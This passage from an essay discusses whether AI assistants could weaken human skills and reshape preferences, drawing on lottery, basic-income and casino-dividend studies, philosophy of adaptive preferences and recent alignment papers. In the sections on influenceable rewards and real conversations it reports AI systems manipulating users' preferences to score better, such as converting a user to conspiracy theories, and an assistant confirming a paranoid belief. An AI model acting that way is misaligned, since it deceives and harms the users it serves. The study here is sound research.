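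The effect of an inheritance on work is hard to isolate, however. Parents may leave more to a child who earns less, and a daughter may give up her job to nurse a dying father and then inherit his house. People can also work less because they expect an inheritance, as Darwin did with medicine. IZA World of Labor notes that people who were going to inherit the most were less likely to be working even before the money arrived. Some heirs, by contrast, use the money to start a business, which usually means longer hours.

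Lotteries avoid most of these problems because chance decides who gets the money. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, followed about 200,000 Swedish players and compared people who had the same chance of winning a given prize. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced the winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average, and the effect lasted for more than ten years. These figures imply that average earnings were

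$$11{,}000 / 0.055 = 200{,}000 \text{ kronor a year}$$

so the prize was worth five years' pay. Given five years' pay for nothing, a typical winner earned about a twentieth less. Most of the reduction came from working shorter hours, and winners were no more likely than anyone else to change employer or occupation.

None of these researchers measured what Carnegie called "talents", and a nurse who works 5% fewer hours is presumably still a good nurse. But the results are some evidence against the claim that people exert themselves mostly because they have to, since winning five years' pay should otherwise have made much more difference than it did. That evidence is limited, because five years' pay doesn't last a lifetime, and a forty-year-old winner who wants to keep her house still has to work.

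### Casino dividends and monthly cheques

Children are a better test than adults of whether people still acquire skills when someone provides for them, because adults who come into money have usually finished learning their trade. Unusually good evidence comes from North Carolina, where researchers were already following 1,420 children when the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino. Since 1996 the tribe has given its adult members equal shares of part of the profits, whether or not they work. The payments were about $6,000 a year on average in the early years.

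Akee and colleagues compared two groups of Cherokee children. Those who were nine when the study began lived with the payments for about six years before adulthood, while those who were 13 did so for only two. To account for other changes in the area, the researchers also looked at local non-Indian children, whose families received no payments. By the age of 21, the younger Cherokee children from the poorest homes had almost a year more schooling, and their parents had not cut back on work. In the version of the study published in 2010, an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households added a year to their children's education and made the children 22% less likely to commit a minor crime at 16 or 17.

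*The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, a review of such programmes, found that children who weren't poor to begin with got no more schooling than before, but no less either. The lack of a decline is the more important result for enfeeblement. The tribe may have helped by attaching a condition to the money. It kept children's own shares in trust and released them at 18 to those who had finished high school, while the others had to wait until 21.

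The benefits seem to have reached the next generation. Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, looked at the test scores of the recipients' grandchildren at about age eight or nine. For each ten years of payments during the mother's childhood, her child scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, which Bruckner and colleagues equate to half a year of school. The gain was relative, as scores in the area were falling and the Cherokee children's scores did not rise in absolute terms.

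*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from an American trial. The trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. People who received it worked one or two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,800 a year lower, and this difference grew as the trial went on.

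How participants used the extra time matters more here, because optimists hope that people who can work less will study or take up something difficult. Participants spent most of it on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even a small rise in time spent on self-improvement, and they found no significant effect on how many people completed a degree, though the estimates were generally larger for younger participants. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) followed the participants' children. Parents supervised them more closely and spent about an eighth more on things like clothes for them, but the children mostly did no better or worse at school.

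Other American trials have mostly been smaller. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. But only four pilots paid 500 or more people, so most of the individual results are imprecise.

### Why an inheritance is not an assistant

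Unearned money makes people work a little less, but most keep working. Its effect on ability is harder to judge because hardly anyone has tested heirs or lottery winners, but there is no sign of the general collapse that Carnegie and the Poor Law commissioners feared. The clearest failures come from places such as the banner garrisons and the Gulf ministries, where people were paid whether or not they were competent. Children did well where parents and schools still expected them to learn. This gives some support to the view that culture can keep people capable when they no longer have to be. Russell hopes it can, but doesn't think anyone can take it for granted.

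These findings may not fully carry over to AI, because cash takes away only part of the reason to practise a skill, while an AI assistant can remove the practice itself. Suppose Marta spends ten hours a week writing reports and then starts receiving $1,000 a month. People in the American trial reduced their work by 5% or 6%, so she might write reports for nine and a half hours instead. If an assistant writes them, she can keep her job, salary and working hours without writing anything.

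*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that earlier machines replaced people only at narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI can increasingly do that too. The paper also predicts that people will stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to replace, even before it replaces them. Darwin's experience suggests that this is right, since he stopped working hard at medicine once he believed his father would leave him enough to live on.

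People who received windfalls also lived among others who still worked. A Swedish lottery winner who thought of quitting had colleagues who would miss him and neighbours who would ask what he did all day. If everyone around him quit too, he would no longer face that social pressure to work. The Cherokee payments are more informative here because they went to a whole community. Parents there kept working, but the payments were about $6,000 a year, which is too little to live on comfortably.

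The rich could also regain lost skills because other people had kept them. When most live-in servants disappeared from British homes in the middle of the twentieth century, people who had never cooked bought cookery books and learned. Those books existed because millions of others had never stopped cooking. If everyone had handed cooking over to an AI two generations earlier, beginners would have had only the AI to ask for help.

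History has very few cases of people who let others make all their decisions. The best known are perhaps the last Merovingian kings of the Franks, who reigned while officials called mayors of the palace ran the kingdom. Charlemagne's biographer Einhard describes a king with long hair and a flowing beard who sat on his throne, gave ambassadors answers he had learned by heart, and travelled in an ox cart. It is unclear whether relying on the mayors enfeebled these kings, as this description suggests, because several came to the throne as children and historians now think some of the others had more power than Einhard allowed. Einhard may have had a reason to play down their power, since he worked for the family that replaced them. The mayors are also a poor comparison for perfectly aligned AI, because one of them, Charlemagne's father Pepin, deposed the last king in 751 and took his crown.

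## Whether reflective endorsement counts when AI shapes preferences

Endorsed dependence is reliance on AI that the dependent person approves of on reflection. Marta's reliance on her assistant would qualify if she said, after long and calm thought, that she was glad to be rid of her accounts and letters. Russell's reply to the enfeeblement worry and Anthropic's "endorse on reflection" rule both allow such dependence. But Marta might approve only because she has come to rely on the assistant. One of the last Merovingian kings might likewise have said honestly that he didn't mind leaving the kingdom to his mayor, but only because he had relied on mayors since childhood.

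Both the reply and the rule assume that people's considered wishes exist independently of the AI. If years with the assistant produced Marta's wishes, her approval is weak evidence that the assistant served her well.

### Two verdicts from one person

Marta can come to want less practice simply because she is rusty and practice has become harder. A deeper change is possible, in which she cares less about competence itself. Suppose that at thirty, when she judges how good a life is, competence counts for 0.8 and ease for 0.2. After ten years with the assistant the weights have reversed. A skilled life scores 1 on competence and 0.3 on ease, while a dependent life scores 0.2 and 1. At thirty she rates the skilled life at

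$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$$

and the other ratings follow in the same way:

| | Skilled life | Dependent life |
|---|---|---|
| Marta at thirty | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Marta at forty | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Marta endorses a different life at each age, so the instruction to "serve her preferences" doesn't determine which one to support. More information wouldn't help, because at both ages she knows exactly what each life is like, and only her view of what matters has changed.

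She changes sides when the weight on competence drops below about 0.47. If the weight falls by a steady 0.06 a year, this happens in the sixth year. Nothing else has to happen that year, and she would probably not notice.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. He distinguished it from deliberate changes of character, as when someone trains himself to want less. The fox's desire changed without his choosing to change it or noticing why it had.

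At thirty, Marta still had the grapes within reach and the assistant only offered her something easier, so her position wasn't quite the fox's. By forty it is closer, because she could regain her skills only with a lot of work, and deciding that they never mattered much would spare her some regret.

But the same suspicion applies to her opinions at thirty. She grew up in a world where people who couldn't manage their own affairs got into trouble, and she may have learned to admire competence because she needed it. If Russell is right that societies honour learning mostly because it is useful, Marta's weight of 0.8 is also an adaptation, to necessity instead of ease. So the fact that her later preference is adaptive is no reason to favour her earlier one.

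### Averaging over a life

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020). As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises it, someone whose values change should base her choices on a weighted combination of what her past, present and future selves value.

If Marta at thirty and Marta at forty count equally, the skilled life averages 0.65 and the dependent life 0.60. If Marta at forty gets more than five-ninths of the weight, the dependent life scores higher. She might well get that much, since she could live another forty years with her new values.

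The choice of which selves to count also matters. Without the assistant, Marta might have kept her old values and rated the skilled life at 0.86 at both ages. If we score each life using only the selves it would produce, the skilled life gets 0.86 and the dependent life gets at most 0.84, even if the later Marta has all the weight. Averaging is a reasonable way to be fair to Marta at every age, but it can't settle the choice until someone decides how much each self counts and whether to include selves who may never exist.

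Citing Pettigrew, Russell asks which version of a person a machine should help when her preferences change over time. Russell finds it hard to explain how a change in preferences could be rational, since it makes a person's future self less likely to do what she now wants. But he also thinks such changes are essential, because babies aren't born with adult preferences. He worries that a machine could subtly alter people's surroundings until their preferences became easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda have long made people easier to rule.

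### When an AI can change what it is scored on

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, formalised this worry in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They begin with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might do better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then eat badly without guilt and be truly satisfied.

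AI researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function scores the result. The AI looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total. The reward function itself never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change by adding a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ comes with its own reward function. An action *a* can now change both the world, *s*, and the person:

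$$(s_t, \theta_t, a_t) \rightarrow (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Marta's situation is ambiguous in this sense. Any definition of alignment for her has to specify whose scores count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates, which fall roughly into four families:

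| Whose scores count | Versions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person as she is when she gives the score | Her scores at each moment, at the end, or only one step ahead | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| One fixed version of her | Her original self, or a "privileged" self that someone has judged to be the right one | The AI may lock in old views or make her miserable, and somebody has to pick the self |
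| The person she would have become without AI | That imagined person's scores, or her own scores as long as the AI leaves her development unchanged | The AI can't help her to develop better preferences, and may be able to do very little |
| Everyone she could become | The AI acts only if none of them would think the result worse than doing nothing | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Their example of Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories, most clearly shows the problem with following a person's preferences as they change. Bob hates the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. Over three steps, an AI that adds up his scores at each moment gains more by converting him than by leaving him alone. An AI that counts only his final opinion will convert him even if it has just one step. Making the AI look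 only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent this kind of influence, because clickbait, for example, scores well immediately and does its damage later.

Marta's later self rates the dependent life at 1 − 0.8*w*, where *w* is the weight she puts on competence. The rating is 0.84 when *w* is 0.2 and 1 when *w* is zero, so an AI trained on her final approval would score best if she stopped caring about competence. It would score equally well if she came to care only about competence and never minded the effort, but that would take years of lessons, while an obliging assistant may be enough to make her stop caring about competence.

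An AI that acts on a person's original preferences avoids this temptation but creates another problem. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. With the AI's encouragement he becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because that is what he originally wanted. An assistant that acts on Marta's preferences at thirty could likewise keep her doing her accounts for decades, in a life that she now rates at 0.44.

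Requiring that no possible self be worse off gives a sensible answer in some versions of Marta's case, even though it sounds hopelessly strict. Suppose that doing nothing would leave her with the skilled life. The dependent life then fails the test because she rates it far lower at thirty. But an assistant that took over only the dullest work might leave her with 0.9 on competence and 0.8 on ease. She would rate that life 0.88 at thirty and 0.82 at forty, both higher than the skilled life, and at forty she would like it almost as much as full dependence. If an arrangement like this is available, much of the conflict between her two selves disappears. The arrangement would still fail the test if she could ever come to care only about competence, because she would then object to losing any of it.

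Carroll and colleagues conclude that every definition they tried either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They use toy examples and assume that the AI already knows everyone's preferences. Real systems would face the same problem with less information. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people help friends whose wishes change.

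They also point out that the same numbers can describe a good change, such as Bob coming to like opera after someone takes him to one. Few people would want to protect him from going again. Because the mathematics is the same for opera and conspiracy theories, someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

### Limiting the influence

Developers could limit how far an AI may change anyone instead of choosing between selves. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose this limit, along with several other constraints, in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that preferences always form through interaction with other people, tools and institutions, so no AI can leave them untouched. They also object to the rule that no possible self may be worse off, because an AI that does nothing always satisfies it.

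One of their constraints is reflective endorsement, which they measure by whether the person, judging by her preferences at the end, would approve of how things went. Marta at forty passes easily, even if the assistant produced those preferences. She also passes their test of inner coherence, which checks for conflict between what a person wants now and what she values in the long run. At thirty, her plans conflicted with what she wanted on tired evenings, but by forty she has stopped minding.

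The constraint that could protect her is the limit on influence. It compares her preferences with a baseline, meaning what they would have been under some other arrangement, and caps the difference. For Marta's weight on competence, a simple version is

$$|w_{\text{with assistant}} - w_{\text{baseline}}| \leq 0.3$$

If she would have stayed at 0.8 without the assistant, the limit keeps her weight from falling below 0.5, and she will go on preferring the skilled life. But if everyone around her has an assistant, she might have drifted to 0.5 without ever using one. The limit then lets her weight fall to 0.2, and she endorses dependence. The limit protects an individual who changes faster than her society, but does little if the whole society changes together.

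Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, but suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. They also accept that a limit on influence would be wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction, because that person may need a large change. Another of their constraints requires an AI to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. This would help Marta in the first few years, but after ten years of the same requests the assistant would have little doubt about what she wants.

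An AI can also hold people back from changing. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated a population in which each person's assistant keeps a running estimate of their values and pulls them towards it. Suppose Marta's weight on competence jumps from 0.2 back to 0.8 after a frightening week without the assistant. If the assistant's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards her new values at each update, the first update raises it from 0.2 to only 0.26, and the assistant keeps treating her as someone who hates accounts. The simulation also produces "trust traps", in which people keep using their assistants because they and the assistants agree, though both are mismatched with the world around them.

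Tomašev and colleagues favour assistants that adapt more readily. Such an assistant would help Marta recover her old values, but it would also have adapted faster to her growing dependence. Their simulation scores people by how well their values fit their surroundings, so in a world built around AI, learning not to care about competence might count as an improvement. They say they are making no ethical claim, and none follows from their model.

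### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how people hand over their judgment to an assistant, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

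These are the rates of severe cases, according to Anthropic:

| Category | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's belief that people are plotting against them | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | A user relies on Claude to say who is in the right | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user has Claude make many of their decisions, or write what they say to a partner | About 1 in 6,000 |

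Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each category. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Users mostly asked for this kind of help. They wanted to know whether they were wrong or what to say next, and seldom argued with the answer.

The value judgment category matters most for endorsed dependence. If Marta asks her assistant whether she should mind relying on it and accepts its answer, the assistant has helped produce her reflective endorsement.

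Sharma and colleagues studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. The share fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts. Some users had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave better ratings than average.

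So people's approval at the time is a poor guide to what they will think later, and even later approval can come from someone who hasn't noticed what went wrong. But the drop in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because expressing regret was one of the signs that someone had acted against their values, and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly.

In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They found no actual distortion of value judgments. These figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that it changed their values, and the people whose values changed the most may be the least likely to complain.

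Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there, and Claude models screened and classified the conversations. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the classifications were within one step on a four-step scale, so the models could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The results aren't flattering to Anthropic, which makes deliberate bias less likely, and the researchers published their instructions to the classifiers. But outsiders can't read the conversations, and other companies' assistants may behave differently.

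The study also covers something narrower than enfeeblement. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to live by their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. Marta's bookkeeping probably wouldn't count either. They also didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't observe the slow change of values that would make her approval suspect.

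They did test whether ordinary training would discourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, then used a preference model, which scores replies much as human raters would, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. This did not much change how often the replies were disempowering. A developer who wants an assistant to protect people's judgment would probably have to train it specifically for that.

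### Everything shapes preferences

Defenders of endorsed dependence can answer that outside influences shape every preference, so if influence disqualified a preference, none would count. Marta's parents and teachers shaped her values long before she had an assistant, and nobody thinks her love of music is suspect because her mother taught her the piano.

This is right, so critics of endorsed dependence need a more specific objection than that the assistant influenced Marta's preferences. Their objection is that Marta's approval did not prove that her mother was a good one, whereas under the reflective reply her approval is what makes the assistant aligned. If the assistant also produces that approval, it influences the result of its own test. The approval may still be warranted, but someone other than the assistant should check it.

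One check is to ask how the preference formed. *Moral Change or Noise? (2025)* argues that alignment should reflect legitimate changes in moral preferences and might ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling them apart requires knowing how each change came about. In Marta's case, we would ask whether the assistant deceived her, flattered her or hid what she was losing. This test would catch Alice's assistant, which talked her out of worrying about her health, but not an honest assistant that changed Marta only by being useful every day. Marta might look back over all ten years and find nothing to object to, but she would be judging them by values that were shaped during those years.

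Another way to test Marta's endorsement is to show her the alternatives. She could spend time with people who run their own affairs, or try bookkeeping again for an afternoon. But an afternoon would only show her what it is like to do bookkeeping badly, just as a few piano lessons don't show a beginner what it is like to play well. She may reject a life she has forgotten how to enjoy. People who have never relied on an assistant have the opposite problem, since a brief trial might not show them how restful it becomes.

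The most demanding check is to have Marta live without AI for a while and then ask her again. There is some precedent in a randomised trial, cited by Kanwal and Tran, in which people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections reported greater well-being. Hunt Allcott and his colleagues, who ran the trial, also found that people continued to use Facebook less after it ended, so their earlier habits were apparently a poor guide to what they would choose after a break. But giving up Facebook for a month is easy compared with giving up an assistant that runs one's finances. Marta would spend the month paying bills late while everyone she knew got instant help, and she might come back more attached to the assistant than before.

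A longer spell without AI would be a fairer test, but it could change her values again. If the weight she gives to competence recovered as slowly as it fell, she would need more than four years to prefer the skilled life. By then she would have adapted to living without AI, and someone could dismiss her new opinion on the same grounds as the old one. Similarly, the neighbour who chose dependence after a month without an assistant has tested his choice more than most people have, but he has not shown that he would make the same choice after five years without one.

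### Evidence that could settle it

Elster suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. If people change their minds because they have learned something, they shouldn't change back when their circumstances do. Researchers could test this with a long trial in which one group uses an obliging assistant and the other uses one that protects their skills, swapping the assistants after several years so that everyone experiences both. The second period would have to be long enough for people to regain their skills or get used to losing them.

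If both groups ended up preferring the skilled life, the contentment of people who had known only dependence would look like an adjustment to having no alternative. If both preferred dependence, the critics would have to accept that people can know what they are giving up and be glad to lose it. If each group preferred whichever life it had lived most recently, people's approval would show only what they were used to, and reflection would not reveal which life they really wanted.

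Nobody has run such a trial, but the last result seems quite possible. If it occurred, a developer could no longer justify an assistant by saying that users endorse it, because they would have endorsed the other assistant too. The result wouldn't prove that either life was better.

Marta could still say in advance what kinds of change she would accept. At thirty, she might not mind caring less about bookkeeping in ten years, but insist on remaining able to change her mind and go back. An assistant could follow this meta-preference without deciding which Marta is the real one. If at forty she thought the condition pointless and asked to drop it, the assistant would again have to choose between her two selves, though over something much smaller than how she should live. Her son couldn't set such a condition, because he has no earlier preferences to consult.

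## Whether individually aligned AI can solve a collective problem

Suppose every assistant does exactly what its own user would want on reflection. A population could still lose its competence and be worse off for it, because many skills mainly benefit people other than those who have them. If Marta knows first aid, it mostly helps whoever collapses near her. If she can follow an argument about taxes, the country gets a slightly better-informed voter, but her own vote will almost certainly never decide an election. If she can keep accounts, she can teach somebody else. An assistant that serves only Marta has no reason to consider these benefits to others unless Marta cares about them.

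### A town of a thousand people

Imagine a town of 1,000 people whose AI does everything for them. Each resident can stay in practice at things the town would need if the AI lost power, such as running the water pumps. This costs a person 3 units of effort. It brings her 1 unit of private benefit, and it makes everyone in the town, herself included, safer by 0.01. If everybody keeps the skill, each resident ends up with

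$$1 + (1{,}000 \times 0.01) - 3 = 8$$

and if nobody does, each gets 0. Everyone would rather have 8. But Marta can't choose between those two towns, because she controls only what she does herself:

| Other residents who keep the skill | Marta's result if she keeps it | Marta's result if she drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.99 | 0 |
| 500 | 3.01 | 5 |
| 999 | 8 | 9.99 |

Whatever the others do, she is 1.99 better off dropping the skill, because she saves 3 and loses only 1.01. The same is true for everyone else, so they all drop it and get nothing.

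If Marta is self-interested, a loyal assistant will advise her to let the skill go, and a year of reflection wouldn't change the advice. Nobody is making a mistake about what is best for her, so this isn't present bias.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin described the same trap with cattle in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herdsman who shares a pasture gains by adding another animal, but together they ruin the pasture. Dividing a commons among smaller groups doesn't necessarily help. In the 1970s, countries began to claim the sole right to fish within two hundred miles of their shores, but Hardin's later Econlib entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, says this only restricted the commons to individual nations. The town would have a similar problem if it split into groups of *n* people who relied only on one another. Each person's 10 units of security would be shared within her own group,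 and she would get back 1 + 10/*n*. That covers her effort of 3 only if the group has five members or fewer, so the skill might survive in groups the size of a household but not in groups the size of a street.

### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) formally model a related problem in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. Someone investing her savings needs to know what a bond is and how soon she will need the money. People usually learn both through the same effort, and some of what they learn about bonds reaches everyone else.

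An AI that tells each person what to buy makes studying less worthwhile. Each person is right to take the advice and study less, because the advice is good and studying is hard work, but they then add less to the common stock of knowledge. As the stock shrinks, the next generation gains less from studying and does even less of it. If the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough, the model ends in "knowledge collapse", with no general knowledge left. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run.

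The condition about effort matters a lot because, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out, collapse is unlikely if professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties keep people learning when AI could meet their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical generations that never overlap, whereas a real society has old people who like passing on what they know. This is a good objection to the claim that knowledge would fall to zero, but it may only delay the decline, since today's children will be the old people of the 2080s and may have less knowledge to pass on.

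Perfectly aligned and very capable AI could also make discoveries itself, which the basic model doesn't include. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow for AI that generates some of its own data, general knowledge still falls but no longer disappears. The town might then keep getting excellent advice that few of its residents could follow.

There are early signs that people are contributing less to shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies which found that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT handles well. When a programmer asks a chatbot in private instead, later readers can't see the answer, which on Stack Overflow can help thousands of them. But people had probably already answered some of the missing questions many times, so the community loses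 very little without them.

### If people care about one another

The residents of the town needn't be selfish. By keeping the skill, Marta gives the other 999 people 9.99 units of security between them. If she values a stranger's gain at a fifth of her own, keeping it is worth

$$1.01 + 0.2 \times 9.99 = 3.008$$

which is just more than the effort of 3. An assistant that serves her reflective preferences should now advise her to practise, and if everyone is like her, the town gets its 8 units each without any agreement or law.

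For some skills, even a little concern for others would be enough. If a skill made a million people safer by 0.01 each, Marta would need to value a stranger's gain at only about 0.0002 of her own. Some people defend voting on these grounds. Most practical skills don't reach a million people, though. Marta can give first aid only to someone nearby, for example.

Even on this reply, people who care less about others can still free ride. If 600 residents give others enough weight and 400 don't, the 600 get 4 each and the 400 get 6 each. The generous may accept that for a while. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of laboratory experiments on this problem reported that people typically contribute about half of what they could at first, and less as the game is repeated.

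It also depends on the others wanting what Marta provides. Her neighbour, who has happily handed everything to his assistant, may see no value in the town being able to run its own pumps. If half the residents agree with him and Marta counts only benefits that people themselves value, she needs a weight of about 0.4.

Competition weakens the reply further. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes an arms race in which people who use less AI than everyone else fall short of the standard the others set, though all of them would prefer to rely on it less. Suppose practising costs Marta an extra unit of pay because her colleagues now produce more than she does. She then needs a weight of about 0.3. If they all practised, she wouldn't lose that extra pay, because her employer would have nobody faster to compare her with.

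### Agreements between assistants

Residents could instead promise to keep the skill if enough others do. Crowdfunding sites already use this sort of condition, collecting people's money only if a project reaches its target. A thousand people would find such an agreement tedious to negotiate, but their AI assistants could do it overnight. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates and tools for collective bargaining among their possible remedies for people's loss of influence, but they don't work out the details.

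Much depends on how many residents must sign. If the agreement takes effect only when all 1,000 do, Marta is better off signing, because refusing would leave her with 0 instead of 8. Nobody can free ride, but any one resident can block the agreement, and her neighbour probably would.

If the agreement needs only 900 signatures, the town can do without him. But then 100 people can get 9 units of security for no effort, while those who sign get 7, so everyone would like to be one of the 100. If each assistant is loyal and good at bargaining, many may hold out for those places, and the deadline could pass with 600 signatures. A lottery for the 100 places would be fairer, if people agreed to hold one.

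People also have to keep their promises. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented villages that had shared pastures for centuries without ruining them, partly because the villagers watched each other and fined anyone who cheated. Assistants could make this kind of monitoring easier by giving everyone a short test each year, though people would lose some privacy.

Firms and states would find such agreements harder than villagers do. If nine accountancy firms agree to keep their staff in practice, the tenth can undercut them. Competition law may also forbid the agreement if it raises prices. No court can reliably make states keep their promises, and a government would struggle to check whether another's generals still made their own decisions, which is harder than counting missiles.

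### Paying people to stay competent

The town could also pass a law that pays 2 units to anyone who passes a yearly test, funded by an equal tax on everyone. Keeping the skill would then bring Marta 1.01 + 2 = 3.01 for an effort of 3, so even a completely selfish resident would do it. If everyone does, the tax and the payment cancel out and each person still gets 8, ignoring the cost of running the tests.

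Paying people to practise accommodates differences between them better than forcing them would. Suppose that 100 residents find practice so unpleasant that it imposes a burden of 15 units on each of them. Making one of them practise would produce only 11 units of benefit, which is less than the burden. If the town pays people instead, these residents can decline, and a tax of 1.8 is enough to pay the 900 who practise, leaving everyone with 7.2.

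Marta's neighbour would still object to paying for security he doesn't value. But the town taxes him for other people's benefit, so this isn't paternalism. Even Mill accepted that a society could make people give evidence in court and do their share of the common defence. Whether that extends to water pumps is a political question, which the town may decide against him.

Governments already require some professionals to stay in practice. In the United States and Europe, airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or a simulator. An airline can't save money by letting its pilots fall below that standard, and it doesn't need to worry that a local rival will.

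MIT's Stone Center, which published Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, sets out a more drastic policy based on their model. A government would first temporarily ban agentic AI, the kind that gives personal recommendations or acts on them, to rebuild public knowledge. It would then permanently cap the AI's accuracy. The cap works in the model, but it means deliberately giving people worse advice. If Marta were choosing a cancer treatment, it would be hard to justify making her assistant less accurate so that she would read more about oncology. In the same model, better ways of sharing what people learn always help, and paying people to write up what they know would not make anyone's medical care worse.

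### When competition outruns what anyone wants

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could push people out of the economy and government even if hardly anyone wanted this and every AI did what it was told. A company with strict human oversight makes decisions more slowly than its rivals. It spends years training each expert, while a rival can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. It also has to pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for its human workers, and few similar requirements apply to AI. As Hendrycks also argues, companies that resist replacing people with AI lose business to those that don't.

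Governments face similar pressures from other governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in public schools partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A state that relied on AI for both would have less reason to pay for its citizens' education, much as oil revenue makes rulers less dependent on taxpayers. Rules that protect human roles would usually require countries to give up some of the benefits of AI, and the more a country gave up, the more it would be tempted to evade the rules. Countries that refused to give up any benefits might become the most powerful.

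The main objection is that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues consider this objection and answer "Not necessarily". Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which puts pressure on the institutions that ought to restrain them. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which did this for decades.

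But the tobacco example also supports the objection. Governments eventually restricted advertising and raised taxes, and the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 40% in the mid-1960s to little more than 10%. People with aligned assistants would also have something smokers in 1955 lacked, a perfectly honest adviser who could tell them what the industry was doing. Companies would have equally capable assistants to help them lobby, so it is hard to say which side would win, but the argument shows only that coordination could fail.

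Competition also threatens people's influence more directly than it threatens their competence. If letting AI make decisions wins customers, a firm has to do it, but it doesn't need its former managers to lose the ability to make them. Practice is expensive while it takes people away from valuable work. If AI ever does all the work better and more cheaply, an employer loses nothing when a bookkeeper spends an hour practising, because it had no other use for her time. The competitive disadvantage of practising might therefore be largest during the transition and shrink afterwards. By then, however, fewer people may remember how to do the work, and some skills are hard to maintain without real responsibility. Surgeons, for example, can practise on simulators, but they eventually need to operate on patients too.

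### One AI with many people to serve

All these replies are indirect ways of getting a thousand separate assistants to act as if they had a common purpose. Having one AI serve the whole town, or making each assistant care about everyone, may seem simpler.

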